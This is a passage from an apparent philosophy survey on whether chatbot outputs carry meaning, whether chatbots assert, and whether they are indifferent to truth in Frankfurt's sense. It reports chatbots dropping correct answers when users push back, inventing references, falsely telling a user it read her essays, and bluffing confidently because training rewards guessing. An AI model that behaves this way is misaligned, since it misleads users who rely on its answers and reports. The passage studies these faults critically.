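Scott and colleagues also moved a vector from one sentence into the other and looked at the ten most likely next tokens. After a swap in the late layers, about 95% of them matched those for the sentence the vector came from, which is not very surprising because little processing remains after those layers. Swaps in the middle layers are more informative. There, 66–79% of the tokens matched, compared with 23–34% in the early layers.

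But the study has a flaw. These models process text from left to right, so the vector at a word can reflect only that word and the words before it. Some test pairs are identical up to and including the ambiguous word, such as "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs". The vectors at "pen" must then be identical, and any difference between the sentences must come from later words. Pairs like the two trunks avoid this problem. Scott and colleagues also cite earlier work by Ma and colleagues, who found that GPT-2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 separate the senses of ambiguous words internally.

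So the claim about vectors fails when the earlier text indicates which sense is relevant, for example when the user has just asked about flying mammals. It may hold if a model begins a text with "A bat is stuck in the window" and has no other context. The model then need not contain anything that favours either sense, and it might continue with flapping wings in one run and a cricket match in another. Sita, by contrast, had the animal in mind before she spoke. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could also accept that a model separates two patterns of use but deny that either pattern stands for an animal. That would be the grounding problem again, however, and the argument would no longer depend on the ambiguity of "bat".

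They also argue that training a model to answer questions is still training it to predict which tokens come next, so any implicit beliefs it has are about correlations between tokens. A similar network, they add, could process proteins or "the brain activity of a fish", and nothing in its vectors would indicate the difference. The comparison with fish proves little, since a nerve impulse doesn't indicate whether it carries sight or sound either. The claim about prediction overlooks training that rewards correct answers. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, suggest that such training can give outputs the function of being true or informative.

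Williams and Bayne also describe research on "function vectors", internal states that represent a task, such as translating into Spanish or naming a country's capital. Researchers could start or interrupt the task across a wide range of texts by intervening on these states. This is some evidence of states that guide behaviour as intentions do. But a state that sets the task of finding a word's opposite involves no audience, so it is still far from the intentions Grice described.

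Finally, Hattiangadi and Schoubye point to random sampling. Sita chooses between different ways of giving the same directions, whereas a model's options may contradict one another, as "Paris" and "Lyon" do. This difference counts against the idea that a model has a settled intention to convey one particular answer whenever someone asks. But an operator can remove the randomness by setting the temperature to zero, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye would not say that the outputs then become meaningful. So randomness cannot be what deprives the outputs of meaning.

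Stone and Stojnić think that chatbot outputs are meaningful, but they give what is probably a better case that chatbots lack communicative intentions. Philosophers usually distinguish an intention from a mere goal by the commitment it involves. Someone who intends to take the train, for example, stops comparing flights. Post-training rewards the kind of replies that raters prefer, which doesn't guarantee that a model is committed to conveying a particular proposition. The rewards also reflect what raters in general liked, not what the current user believes. This case works best against full Gricean intentions. It is easier to deny that models have such demanding intentions, but it is also harder to believe that every meaningful word depends on one.

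### Meaning without the speaker's intention

Stone and Stojnić present the whole dispute as a choice between three claims that cannot all be true:

1. Chatbots produce meaningful language.
2. Their language is meaningful only if they have communicative intentions.
3. They do not have communicative intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that chatbots' language is meaningful. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, in a 2025 defence of AI cognition, hold that chatbots do have intentions. Stone and Stojnić deny that meaning requires communicative intentions, for people as well as machines.

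Much of their evidence comes from human mistakes. A quiz contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but accidentally says "rats". The contestant has still said something false and loses the point. In another example, a doctor wants Mary, the patient in Room 9, to have her medicine at six o'clock. He looks at a watch that stopped at four, points to the room and says "She should receive her medication in two hours." In fact it is five o'clock, and Mary has swapped rooms with Jane. A nurse who gives Jane the medicine at seven has followed the doctor's instructions, although they were not the instructions he had in mind.

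Stone and Stojnić argue that which word someone has used depends on which item their language system selected, and on that item's history. "Racket" meaning a noise and "racket" meaning sports equipment are separate items with separate histories. A language model acquires something comparable, because training associates some occurrences of "racket" with "tennis" and "serve" and others with "din" and "banging". The conventions of English then supply the meaning. They compare this to a chess program, whose outputs count as chess moves even though the program forms no intention to follow the rules.

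They treat context in a similar way. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" refers to Phil if the poking was a result of the tickling, and to Stanley if the sentence compares two similar acts. Stone and Stojnić argue that rules of language determine who "him" refers to, and that a speaker cannot override the rules just by having someone else in mind.

The mistakes show that a word can have its meaning when the speaker didn't intend to use that word, but not that it can have its meaning when the speaker has no intentions at all. The contestant and the doctor were both trying to say something in English, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that this is why English conventions applied. The pronoun example has a similar gap. The rules determine who "him" refers to only after something has determined whether the sentence reports a result or makes a comparison, and the speaker's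 intention is an obvious candidate for what determines this.

Stone and Stojnić would probably answer that the process of producing the sentence selects one structure or the other. If so, the two sides are closer than their conclusions suggest, because both describe something internal that leads to the use of a word. Hattiangadi and Schoubye take it to be a concept and call it an implicit intention, while Stone and Stojnić call it selection. The two sides disagree mainly about whether it has to belong to someone with beliefs.

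### Meaning borrowed from other people

Lederman and Mahowald keep a role for intentions but allow them to belong to someone other than whatever produced the text. A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare because the biographer did, even if the page fell into the copier by accident. They call this derivative meaning. The idea is harder to apply to chatbots, which often produce sentences that nobody has written before.

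In Lederman and Mahowald's solution, a sentence's meaning has two causes. Individual words inherit meaning from their uses in the training text. The whole sentence is meaningful if the process that assembled it is sensitive to whether the training text was intelligible, so that intelligible text leads to intelligible output and gibberish leads to gibberish. A program that copies single words at random might produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564" by a fluke, but Lederman and Mahowald judge that the result would not be a meaningful sentence. A program that takes the same sentence and replaces the name might output "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is new and false, but meaningful.

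In reply, Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that photocopies have meaning, but say this is because a copier preserves the author's text. They then pose a dilemma about chatbots. A chatbot's text is intelligible if someone could understand it. If understanding requires the reader and the producer to arrive at the same interpretation, nobody can understand a chatbot, because it has no interpretation to share. If understanding does not require this, intelligibility is worth very little, because any string is intelligible in some possible language.

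Hattiangadi and Schoubye add a thought experiment about English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If people had written the training data in English*, with all the statistical patterns unchanged, the model would have learned the same weights and produced the same strings. They conclude that models are sensitive only to patterns that happen to accompany intelligibility.

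The case of English* is a weak objection because it applies equally to a photocopier. A copier would make the same marks from a book in English* as from an identical-looking book in English, and the two copies would mean different things, as one would expect if meaning comes from the source. The dilemma also leaves out half of Lederman and Mahowald's account. They say that the history of the words connects a string to English, so they don't rely on the string being intelligible in some language or other.

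New sentences are a more serious difficulty. A photocopier repeats claims that somebody made, but many of the claims in a chatbot's reply are ones that nobody has made before. Lederman and Mahowald have to say that assembling meaningful words in a reliably intelligible way is enough to produce a meaningful sentence. They support this mainly with their judgments about examples, and they doubt that their account covers names that a model invents.

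### Meaning as make-believe

If chatbots' outputs are meaningless, we need to explain how people can learn from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain this with "ersatz meaning". Someone who finds an ant trail shaped like "A bat is stuck in the window" will naturally read it as if a competent English speaker had written it, though if pressed she will agree that it means nothing. They think people treat chatbots in the same way. A user who asks whether any mammals can fly, and is told that a bat can, takes "bat" to mean the animal because that makes the answer relevant and probably true. On this view, a user who took it to mean sports equipment would have chosen a poor reading but would not have misunderstood the answer, because it has no meaning to misunderstand. The same account would presumably explain how Hattiangadi and Schoubye learned the average height of five-year-old boys from ChatGPT.

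In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) also holds that the outputs are literally meaningless, but describes the pretence in more detail. Mallory treats the chatbot as a fictional character and its text as a prop in a game of make-believe, like a doll that children imagine to be a baby. Such games can teach people about the real world. For example, saying that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot invites someone to imagine Italy as a boot, and tells them where the town is.

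One of Mallory's examples is ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was alarmed when his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room while she used it. He saw this as delusional thinking. Mallory thinks she was no more deluded than someone who cries at a play, and may have wanted privacy to write about personal matters.

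On both views people interpret the text by pretending. But for Mallory the prop and the game determine what the players should imagine, so a user who took "bat" for sports equipment could be making a mistake within the game. That fits ordinary practice better than the idea of a bad bet. ChatGPT assured Amanda Guinzburg that it was reading every word of her essays, and both views have the awkward implication that this was not literally false. Guinzburg also doesn't seem to have been pretending when she asked whether it was really reading them. Mallory accepts that some users are sincerely mistaken, but make-believe explains less as the number of such users grows.

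Williams and Bayne object that Mallory treats chatbots too much like pocket calculators, which also display marks without intending anything by them. Mallory accepts the comparison and thinks the difference lies in how convincing the character is. Williams and Bayne think chatbots are also closer than calculators to human speakers in substance, partly because chatbots may have internal states that resemble beliefs.

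### Can a chatbot assert anything?

An actor's line in a play is meaningful, but the actor is not asserting it. So even if Stone and Stojnić are right that a chatbot's words have meaning, that doesn't settle whether a chatbot ever claims that something is true. Cappelen and Dever note in *Making AI Intelligible* that philosophers have variously defined assertion by its norms, its effects, its causes or the commitments that come with it.

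If assertion requires the intentions Grice described, a chatbot can assert something only if it aims to change what the user believes, partly by getting the user to recognise that aim. Williams and Bayne report that research up to 2024 found language models unreliable at reasoning about people's minds. Those results are weak evidence about current models. Even a perfect score would show only that a model can reason about what people believe, not that it replies in order to change those beliefs.

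Requiring intentions may also exclude too much. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) discusses an airport announcement that counts as an assertion when an employee makes it over a loudspeaker. It is not obvious why the same announcement should stop being an assertion when a computer makes it. Someone who insists on intentions can call the computer's version a "quasi-assertion", but this label does not show that passengers learn from it differently.

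Other philosophers define assertion by commitment. A person who asserts something becomes responsible for it, and should defend it against reasonable challenges, avoid contradicting it and withdraw it if it turns out to be unsupported. Chatbots already behave like this to a considerable extent. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that more is necessary, because it must be possible to sanction an asserter. As Williams and Bayne explain the argument, this involves three conditions:

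- other people keep track of the speaker's credibility;
- the speaker is sensitive to their doing so;
- losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Users can keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, and human ratings during post-training make some chatbots sensitive to people's assessments. But Butlin and Viebahn point out that the same could be true of a thermometer. They imagine one with a button for reporting wrong readings, which cleans and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. It still asserts nothing, and they think this is because it has no interests that a loss of credibility could harm. To have interests, a system would probably have to be conscious or care about something, and they see little reason to think that current chatbots meet either condition. One difficulty for this view is that a dying person can make assertions even if losing credibility will no longer harm them.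 Butlin and Viebahn could reply that a dying person, unlike the thermometer, still has interests.

Perhaps, then, someone else makes the assertion through the chatbot. When a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour, the request is his, although she says the words. Similarly, a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines can stand behind what the system writes. Williams and Bayne reply that general-purpose chatbots usually have nobody in the father's position, since no person decided what the reply should say. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* adds the objection that the commitments in a conversation belong to the speaker. A company can accept liability for a false reply without having made a claim to the user.

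Williams and Bayne propose that chatbots are "proto-asserters". A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today only partly understands her words, other people's minds and the norms of assertion, but she comes close to asserting that she went to the zoo. Chatbots also have some but not all of the features of an asserter, though in a different combination from a toddler's. They may understand many words better than a toddler does, and their behaviour follows the norms of assertion more closely.

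Following the norms can be superficial, however. Stone and Stojnić cite research showing that chatbots often abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it, whereas a speaker should withdraw a claim because there is reason to think it false.

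## The argument that chatbots are indifferent to truth

A speaker who gives up a correct answer as soon as someone objects does not seem to care much whether it was correct. Some philosophers think this indifference is the basic problem with chatbots, and that it affects their right answers as much as their wrong ones. They call the outputs "bullshit", in the sense the philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the word in a 1986 essay.

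### Liars and bullshitters

A liar needs a view about what is true. Frankfurt (2005), in *On Bullshit*, gives the example of someone who lies about how much money he has in his pocket. He thinks he knows the real amount and names a different one, so what he says still depends on what he believes is true. A bullshitter says whatever suits his purpose, whether or not it is true. Frankfurt describes a Fourth of July orator who declares that God guided the Founding Fathers. The orator wants the audience to think of him as a patriot, and is not trying to deceive anyone about American history.

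Bullshit in Frankfurt's sense can be true. He compares it to a counterfeit, which may be an exact copy of the real thing but is still fake because of how it was made. A good bluffer is often right, so counting a chatbot's mistakes cannot settle whether it bullshits.

Frankfurt is less clear about whether bullshit has to involve deception. He says that its essence is indifference to how things are, but also that a bullshitter always misrepresents what he is up to. One of his examples shows indifference without any obvious deception. Fania Pascal, who knew the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, had just had her tonsils out and told him that she felt like a run-over dog. Wittgenstein replied in disgust that she didn't know what a run-over dog feels like. Frankfurt takes him to be objecting that she wasn't trying to describe her feeling accurately.

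Philosophers usually draw four conditions from Frankfurt's essay. A bullshitter:

1. does not care whether what they say is true;
2. does not care what the audience comes to believe about the subject;
3. intends the audience to think that they are not bullshitting;
4. is not lying, because nobody can do both at once.

A politician who tells a town's residents that they make it a wonderful place may meet all four conditions if he has no idea whether this is true and only wants to seem sincere. Critics have offered counterexamples to each condition, but until recently everyone in the debate assumed that a bullshitter has a mind.

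### Soft and hard bullshit

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, applied Frankfurt's idea to chatbots in *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (*Ethics and Information Technology*, 2024). They count any utterance as bullshit if the speaker is indifferent to its truth, and they distinguish two kinds. In hard bullshit, the speaker also intends to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to, as when a student who hasn't done the reading tries to sound knowledgeable. Soft bullshit, such as Pascal's remark and many advertisements, involves no such intention. The makers of Marlboro's cowboy advertisements probably did not expect anyone to think that they believed smokers were brave.

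Their argument that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit goes by cases:

1. Either ChatGPT has intentions or it doesn't.
2. If it has none, it does not intend to tell the truth.
3. If it has some, they reflect its design, which aims at convincing text and not at accurate text. So again it does not intend to tell the truth.
4. Either way, it is indifferent to the truth of what it says, and its outputs are bullshit.

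The conclusion applies to true outputs as well as false ones. In *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* (2024), a Scientific American article, the same three philosophers write that ChatGPT is "bullshitting even when it says true things". They accept that it will often be right, because it imitates what people write, and people write more truths than a random process would.

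"ChatGPT is Bullshit" is more cautious about hard bullshit. Its argument starts from the resemblance between training and artificial selection. Many philosophers think that selection gives things functions, as breeding gave sheepdogs the function of herding. The paper argues that ChatGPT's function is to imitate human speech, and that in doing so it presents itself as a conversational partner with beliefs and purposes, which misleads people about what it is. The paper also appeals to the intentional stance, arguing that someone who attributes to ChatGPT a desire to tell the truth will predict its behaviour badly, and will do better by attributing a desire to pass as a normal speaker.

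Imitation is not always deception, however. A flight simulator's function is to imitate an aircraft, but it doesn't mislead the pilots who train in it. Likewise, a chatbot that says it is a computer program isn't passing itself off as a person. The claim about prediction holds for some questions but not others. Hicks, Humphries and Slater cite researchers who asked ChatGPT for evidence on a biological topic and got five references to papers that did not exist, with identification numbers belonging to unrelated papers. We would expect that behaviour if ChatGPT wanted to sound right. But supposing that a chatbot aims at the truth is enough to predict what it will say about the capital of Spain.

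### Is having no attitude a kind of indifference?

If ChatGPT has no intentions, it has no intention to tell the truth. Calling it *indifferent* to truth is a further step, because people normally use that word for someone who could have cared. The philosophers Gunkel and Coghlan raised this objection in 2025. In *Output first*, Wyatt (2026) explains their point that a human bullshitter doesn't care whether certain claims are true but is capable of caring, while it is very doubtful that a chatbot is.

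Hicks, Humphries and Slater anticipate part of this objection. They agree that calling a rock a bullshitter would be absurd, even though a rock cannot care about truth, and that a book can contain bullshit without being a bullshitter. They answer that ChatGPT, unlike a rock or a book, produces text itself and seems to perform speech acts independently of its users and designers. Its design also makes it good at convincing people.

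This answer deals with rocks and books, but a pocket calculator is a harder case. A calculator has no intentions, so it doesn't intend to tell the truth, yet it produces results that people read as claims, such as that 17 times 23 is 391. If lacking that intention were enough, the calculator would be a soft bullshitter too. The obvious reply is that engineers designed the calculator to give correct answers, while OpenAI designed ChatGPT to sound right. If so, both halves of the argument by cases depend on the same claim about the designers' aims, and the supposition that ChatGPT has no intentions adds nothing.

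### What training rewards

Hicks, Humphries and Slater support their claim about design mainly by pointing to next-word prediction. But prediction rewards a model for matching whatever comes next, even in clumsy and implausible text, so it doesn't aim at convincing text either. Human ratings introduce a preference for convincing text, and post-training can also reward correctness. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, list factual accuracy among the aims of fine-tuning, and OpenAI called it a significant focus of its work in 2023. Gunkel and Coghlan argue that models fine-tuned for correctness appear to track the truth, so calling them wholly indifferent to it is misleading.

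Hicks, Humphries and Slater say that ChatGPT tracks truth only "indirectly, and incidentally". Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, accepts that the tracking is indirect but does not think this amounts to indifference. A compass responds only to the Earth's magnetic field, but it still helps people find north. Similarly, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" also makes the sentence true.

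Routledge's example involves only prediction, so a sceptic can still say the match with the truth is incidental. That is much harder to say when training rewards code only for passing its tests, because code that merely looks right earns no reward. If selection gives a system its functions, as the argument for hard bullshit assumes, such training gives the model the function of being correct.

A defender of the argument might say that the model gives correct answers only to get a reward. Frankfurt allows that a bullshitter pays attention to the facts when they help him get away with what he says. But a quiz contestant who only wants the prize money also treats the truth as a means, and she isn't bullshitting when she gives an answer she has worked out. Unlike a bluffer, who only has to satisfy his listeners, she has to be right, or at least match the answer on the host's card.

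She might still guess when she doesn't know. In 2025 OpenAI researchers argued that standard training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, and a simple scoring rule shows how this can happen. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. If a guess has probability *p* of being right, it earns *p* points on average, which beats admitting ignorance whenever *p* is above zero. Now suppose that a wrong answer costs *c* points. The average score for guessing becomes

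$$p - c(1-p)$$

and this is above zero only if *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of three points, a model does better by answering only if it has more than a 75% chance of being right. So the second half of the argument by cases fails for a model that developers train in this way, because the model gains by being right. But unless mistakes cost something, the training gives the model no reason to distinguish between knowing and guessing, and a confident guess is close to what people ordinarily call bluffing.

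Human ratings can encourage bluffing too. DeVilling (2025) argues in *The Polite Liar* that raters prefer confident, complete and polite answers and mark a model down for admitting that it doesn't know, so training on their ratings teaches the model to sound sure whatever its evidence. DeVilling calls this "structural indifference", because it comes from the reward and requires no attitude on the model's part, and describes the result as "bullshit without bullshitter". In one example from October 2024, a chatbot told a user that it was 3:47 p.m. in Tokyo. When the user questioned this, the chatbot admitted that it had no access to the current time.

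Some of DeVilling's other examples are less convincing. One is a model's statement, made without shipping data, that a package should arrive in three to five business days, "based on typical shipping times". DeVilling calls this fabricated, but the statement includes its basis and may well be a reasonable estimate. DeVilling also faults a model for supplying code that uses a "hypothetical" library when the user had asked for such code, though the model did invent a claim about the library's speed. DeVilling goes too far in suggesting that ratings carry no information about truth. Raters notice some mistakes, so true answers have some advantage, but raters cannot reward accuracy they cannot recognise.

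DeVilling's most useful point is that a model's wording can mislead people even when its confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose a model is 70% confident in each of 50 answers and gets 35 of them right. If it words all 50 as flat statements, someone who trusts them will be wrong 15 times without warning. DeVilling proposes rewarding models for expressing only as much confidence as they have grounds for. A model could state an answer plainly when it is more than 90% confident, qualify it at 60–80%, and say that it is unsure below 60%.

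### Can something that says nothing bullshit?

Frankfurt's bullshitter makes claims that are true or false. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that chatbots' outputs are meaningless, a chatbot that produces "The capital of France is Paris" has made no claim whose truth it could be indifferent to. So a critic cannot call the outputs both literally meaningless and literally bullshit in Frankfurt's sense.

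Hicks, Humphries and Slater avoid this problem by citing Mandelkern and Linzen to support the view that the sentences usually have meaning. They add that people who disagree can still talk as if the outputs expressed claims, in the spirit of Mallory's make-believe. But then the bullshitting would also be make-believe, and it would be harder to explain why "bullshit" describes chatbots better than "hallucination" does. Their argument fits better with Stone and Stojnić's view that meaning does not require intentions.

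Fisher, another philosopher, replied to Hicks, Humphries and Slater in the same journal later in 2024, and argued that producing meaningful words is not enough to count as saying something. The wind in the trees may make the same sound as a person saying "shhh", and stones on a beach may happen to spell "hi". Neither the wind nor the stones have said anything, because saying something normally requires certain intentions. If a chatbot has no intentions, it doesn't say anything either, so it cannot be indifferent to the truth of what it says.

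Fisher still thinks the comparison with bullshit is worth keeping, because a chatbot's reply, by design, plays the same part in a conversation as a person's answer. Fisher therefore defines "mindless bullshitting", which requires no mental states. A system does this when it answers a fact-seeking prompt with something that could be true or false, without having assessed whether it is true. Because the definition covers only fact-seeking prompts, a chatbot isn't bullshitting when somebody asks it for a story. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) points out a similar limit on Frankfurt's concept. A chatbot's "I apologize for the confusion" may be empty, but it is not bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, because nobody expects an apology to track the truth as an assertion does.

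On Fisher's definition, a chatbot stops bullshitting if it checks its answers. In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe how John Major, a former British prime minister, fell in a pond. ChatGPT replied that Major had misstepped at the water's edge during a countryside visit in the summer of 1992, and that photographers had captured the scene. When Fisher entered the same prompt in November, ChatGPT replied that there was no documented incident like this. It seemed to Fisher that ChatGPT had begun to check its answers.

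These two replies are weak evidence of checking. Random sampling alone can make replies to the same prompt differ. OpenAI may also have trained the model to challenge false assumptions in questions more often. In that case the November reply, like the October one, would have come from unchecked prediction and would be bullshit by Fisher's definition, even though it was sensible. Fisher does not claim to know what caused the change, and uses the example mainly to show what checking could achieve.

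A system could check a draft against reference texts before showing it to the user, or it could hand the question to another program. ChatGPT, for example, could use Wolfram|Alpha, which can calculate the distance between two cities from their coordinates. Fisher doesn't require the sources to be good or the answers to be true. People who trust a bad source can be wrong without bullshitting, and Fisher applies the same standard to machines.

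One difficulty is that people often answer sincerely without checking. A geography teacher can tell her class the capital of France without looking it up, because she learned it years ago and her own teachers would have corrected a mistake. If developers rewarded a model for being right, some of its answers also result from earlier corrections, and it isn't clear why a check should count only if it happens while the model is answering. It can also be hard to say what counts as assessing the truth. Some methods Fisher mentions use a second language model to compare an answer with reference texts. If the first model's predictions involve no assessment of truth, we need a reason to think the second model's do.

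### Designers, users and agents

A year before the Glasgow article, the biologists Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu suggested in Undark's *ChatGPT Isn't 'Hallucinating.' It's Bullshitting* (2023) that the people who build chatbots may be the ones indifferent to truth. They accept that bullshit requires somebody's intent but say that it need not be the chatbot's. By their account, an algorithm bullshits if its creators designed it to impress or persuade people without taking care that its output is true, so ChatGPT was working as designed when it claimed that 2.5 billion people live on Mars.

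This proposal requires no mental states in the machine, and it fits Frankfurt's remark that the trouble with a counterfeit is how it was made. It also makes the charge of bullshitting depend on the company's attitude. If two developers ended up with identical models, one by working hard at accuracy and the other by trying only to please users, only the second developer's chatbot would be bullshitting. Bergstrom and Ogbunu infer the designers' attitude from how chatbots worked in 2023. OpenAI's statement that it was working on accuracy doesn't prove them wrong, since a company can say this without taking much care over it. Better evidence would be what the company rewards in training and how it treats errors it knows about.

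Hicks, Humphries and Slater also blame some users. A student who hands in a chatbot's essay may not care whether it is true, as long as the marker thinks an attentive student wrote it. In that case the student is a bullshitter in Frankfurt's full sense and the chatbot is the tool. This doesn't apply to someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine because they want to know the answer.

Other critics say that Frankfurt's concept applies only to agents. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* objects to applying it to a "non-agentive system". *The intellectual bankruptcy of anti-AI academic alarmism*, a reply to the philosophers Flenady and Sparrow, argues that calling AI output bullshit confuses human intent with the workings of a statistical system. Frankfurt's text partly supports these critics. He reasons that if humbug, a close relative of bullshit, always involves an intention to deceive, then whether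 something is humbug must depend partly on the speaker's state of mind.

Routledge adds that Frankfurt was morally criticizing people who pursue an ulterior motive without regard for the truth. Singers and actors rehearsing a script are indifferent to whether their lines are true, but they aren't bullshitting. Routledge thinks the same is true of chatbots, because they have no ulterior motive. The comparison leaves out the audience, who often ask chatbots for information but don't ask an actor on stage for it. Fisher's restriction to fact-seeking prompts captures this difference. Routledge's argument about blame is stronger, because if there is no motive behind a false answer, the moral criticism has to be directed at somebody other than the chatbot.

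*Machine Bullshit* (2025), by contrast, treats AI systems as agents that can bullshit in Frankfurt's full sense, and introduces a "Bullshit Index" to measure how indifferent they are to truth. If chatbots are agents, however, the argument by cases is harder to make, because a lack of intentions can no longer be the reason for calling them indifferent. It then takes evidence to show what a particular model is aiming at.

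### Judging the output

Another response looks at what chatbots produce instead of their attitudes. Wyatt compares two cases. In one, ChatGPT lists five articles on theories of truth, none of which exists. In the other, Claude reviews a draft article and finds real flaws that the author had missed. Most people would call the list bullshit and the review helpful, but Hicks, Humphries and Slater have to call both bullshit.

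Wyatt builds on the account of the philosopher Florian Cova, who thinks of bullshit as something that seems valuable until one looks at it closely. For example, a waiter in a pompous French restaurant tells a visitor the grand name of a dish, which begins "Prince of the Seas" and promises a Provençal sauce, and then brings sardines in oil. The name isn't random, since an experienced diner might guess what it stands for, but it misleads the visitor about how interesting the dish is. In Wyatt's simpler version, an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it doesn't further any of the inquiry's aims. A system is bullshitting when it carries out a process that produces bullshit more often than not.

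Wyatt's account separates ChatGPT's list from Claude's review without attributing attitudes to either system, but it loses much of what Frankfurt meant by bullshit. A careful historian who checks the best available sources and still gives a wrong date may not further the inquiry, yet people would call that a mistake, not bullshit. The dinner guest who guesses "Paris" just to seem well travelled has furthered an inquiry into the capital of France, so on Wyatt's account the answer isn't bullshit, though for Frankfurt it is a typical case. Wyatt does allow that someone can be bullshitting without producing any bullshit, but only if the process usually goes wrong, and this guest might be a good guesser.

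People can use Wyatt's account to judge whether a chatbot's answer is any good, while Frankfurt's is about whether the process behind the answer gives them a reason to trust it before they have checked it.

### The dispute over "hallucination"

Researchers and companies usually call chatbots' false statements "hallucinations". OpenAI researchers used the word in 2025 for cases where a model confidently generates an answer that isn't true. Hicks, Humphries and Slater object that people who hallucinate seem to perceive something that isn't there, while a language model doesn't perceive anything. They also object that a hallucination is a failure of something that normally works, as when Macbeth sees a dagger, whereas ChatGPT makes up a court case by the same process that produces its true statements. Bergstrom and Ogbunu also object that the word suggests a malfunction.

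Errors may still deserve their own name even though the same process produces correct answers. Human memory may work in much the same way whether it is right or wrong, and people still find it useful to say that someone has misremembered. The objection does show that "hallucination" is a poor explanation of why errors happen.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater also reject the word "lie" for chatbots' false answers. On the traditional definition, a liar says something he believes is false and intends someone else to believe it. A chatbot with no beliefs or intentions cannot lie in this sense, though the word would be harder to rule out for one that has them. The journalist Benj Edwards preferred "confabulation", because people who confabulate fill gaps in their memory without meaning to deceive anyone. Hicks, Humphries and Slater reply that this term again makes the false answers sound exceptional,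 as if the chatbot were otherwise reporting what it remembers.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater think the choice of word has practical consequences. They argued in 2024 that "hallucination" suggests the remedy is to give the chatbot better inputs, such as a database, and that attempts to do this had largely failed. This was too pessimistic, because retrieved material substantially improved GPT-4's accuracy on FreshQA, though it cannot guarantee a true answer. They also worry that talk of hallucination makes chatbots seem human and shifts blame away from the people who build and use them. Gunkel and Coghlan point out that "bullshitter" has the same disadvantage, because it is a word for a person with a particular fault.

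Pantsar and Fabry reject three psychological metaphors for chatbot errors: hallucination, confabulation and bullshitting. Hallucination is a kind of perception, so it is the wrong sort of process to compare with producing language, which is a kind of action. Confabulation often concerns events in a person's own past, and there is no evidence that chatbots have memories of this kind. Psychologists and philosophers also disagree about what "hallucination" and "confabulation" mean when applied to people, which limits how much either term can explain about machines. Pantsar and Fabry ask what anyone would lose by giving up all three metaphors. In a footnote to its report on GPT-4, OpenAI acknowledged that "hallucination" might give people a wrong idea of how the model learns, but it used the term anyway.

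A chatbot's mistakes can be described more plainly. A reference to a paper that does not exist is a fabricated reference, and a wrong date is an error, whatever caused them. But these descriptions omit Hicks, Humphries and Slater's warning that correct answers may come from the same guesswork as wrong ones.

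## The view that beliefs and intentions are attributed by function

Whether a chatbot knows or only guesses that Paris is the capital of France depends partly on what a belief is. Many philosophers think a belief is whatever plays a certain role, such as guiding what someone says and does, no matter what the believer is made of. On this view, a chatbot could have beliefs and intentions if something in it played the right roles.

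The role comes from how we explain behaviour in everyday life. Frankish (2024) points out in *What are large language models doing* that we habitually explain what people and animals do by attributing beliefs and desires to them. These explanations rely on unspoken generalisations, such as that people tend to do what they believe will satisfy their desires. Philosophers call this practice folk psychology, and they disagree about what makes its explanations true.

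### Three ways to predict a chess program

Daniel Dennett introduced the intentional stance in a 1971 article, using a chess-playing computer as the main example. Suppose a player attacks the computer's queen with a pawn and wants to predict the computer's next move. There are three ways to do this.

- From the *physical stance*, the player calculates what the voltages in the circuits will do. This would work in principle for any physical object, but it would take far too long.
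- From the *design stance*, the player relies on how the program is supposed to work. If it looks five moves ahead and scores each resulting position, counting nine points for a queen, the player can go through the same steps by hand. The prediction fails if the machine is broken.
- From the *intentional stance*, the player supposes that the computer wants to win, knows the rules and can see that its queen is in danger. It will probably save the queen.

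Predicting what a system will do from the intentional stance takes a few seconds and requires no knowledge of its code. *Agents and Philosophy*, a survey page on AI agents, presents the stance as a practical choice, which people make when it predicts well for little effort, whether or not the system "really" has mental states. Dennett thought the stance also picks out a real pattern in behaviour. He imagined Martians whose physics is so good that they can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he dials to order some shares. If they can only make physical predictions, they will miss that he could have placed the same order in countless other ways, with the same effect on the market. Similarly, two chess programs with different code, running on different hardware, will both save the queen, though their physical descriptions have little in common. For Dennett, to have beliefs is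 to behave in a way that fits such a pattern reliably and in enough detail.

People can also say that a thermostat wants the room to be warmer, so the explanation has to be a good one. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that it should be simpler than the alternatives and make accurate predictions in a wide range of circumstances, including ones that never happen. "The apple wants to reach the ground" is simple, but it predicts badly, since an animal that wanted to reach the ground would climb around a branch, while an apple just rests on it. Explaining someone's coffee purchase through cell biology might yield accurate predictions, but the explanation would be enormously complicated. A thermostat's mechanism is so simple that saying it wants something adds almost nothing to a description of how it works.

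A chatbot is more like the chess program than the thermostat, but its aim is harder to identify because conversation, unlike chess, has no rules that define winning. A chatbot that says "Paris" might be trying to inform the user, please them, or just make a fitting reply. These aims lead to different predictions only when they conflict, for example when a user insists on a wrong answer. Hicks, Humphries and Slater took the intentional stance when they attributed to ChatGPT a desire to pass as a normal speaker.

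### Behaviour and internal states

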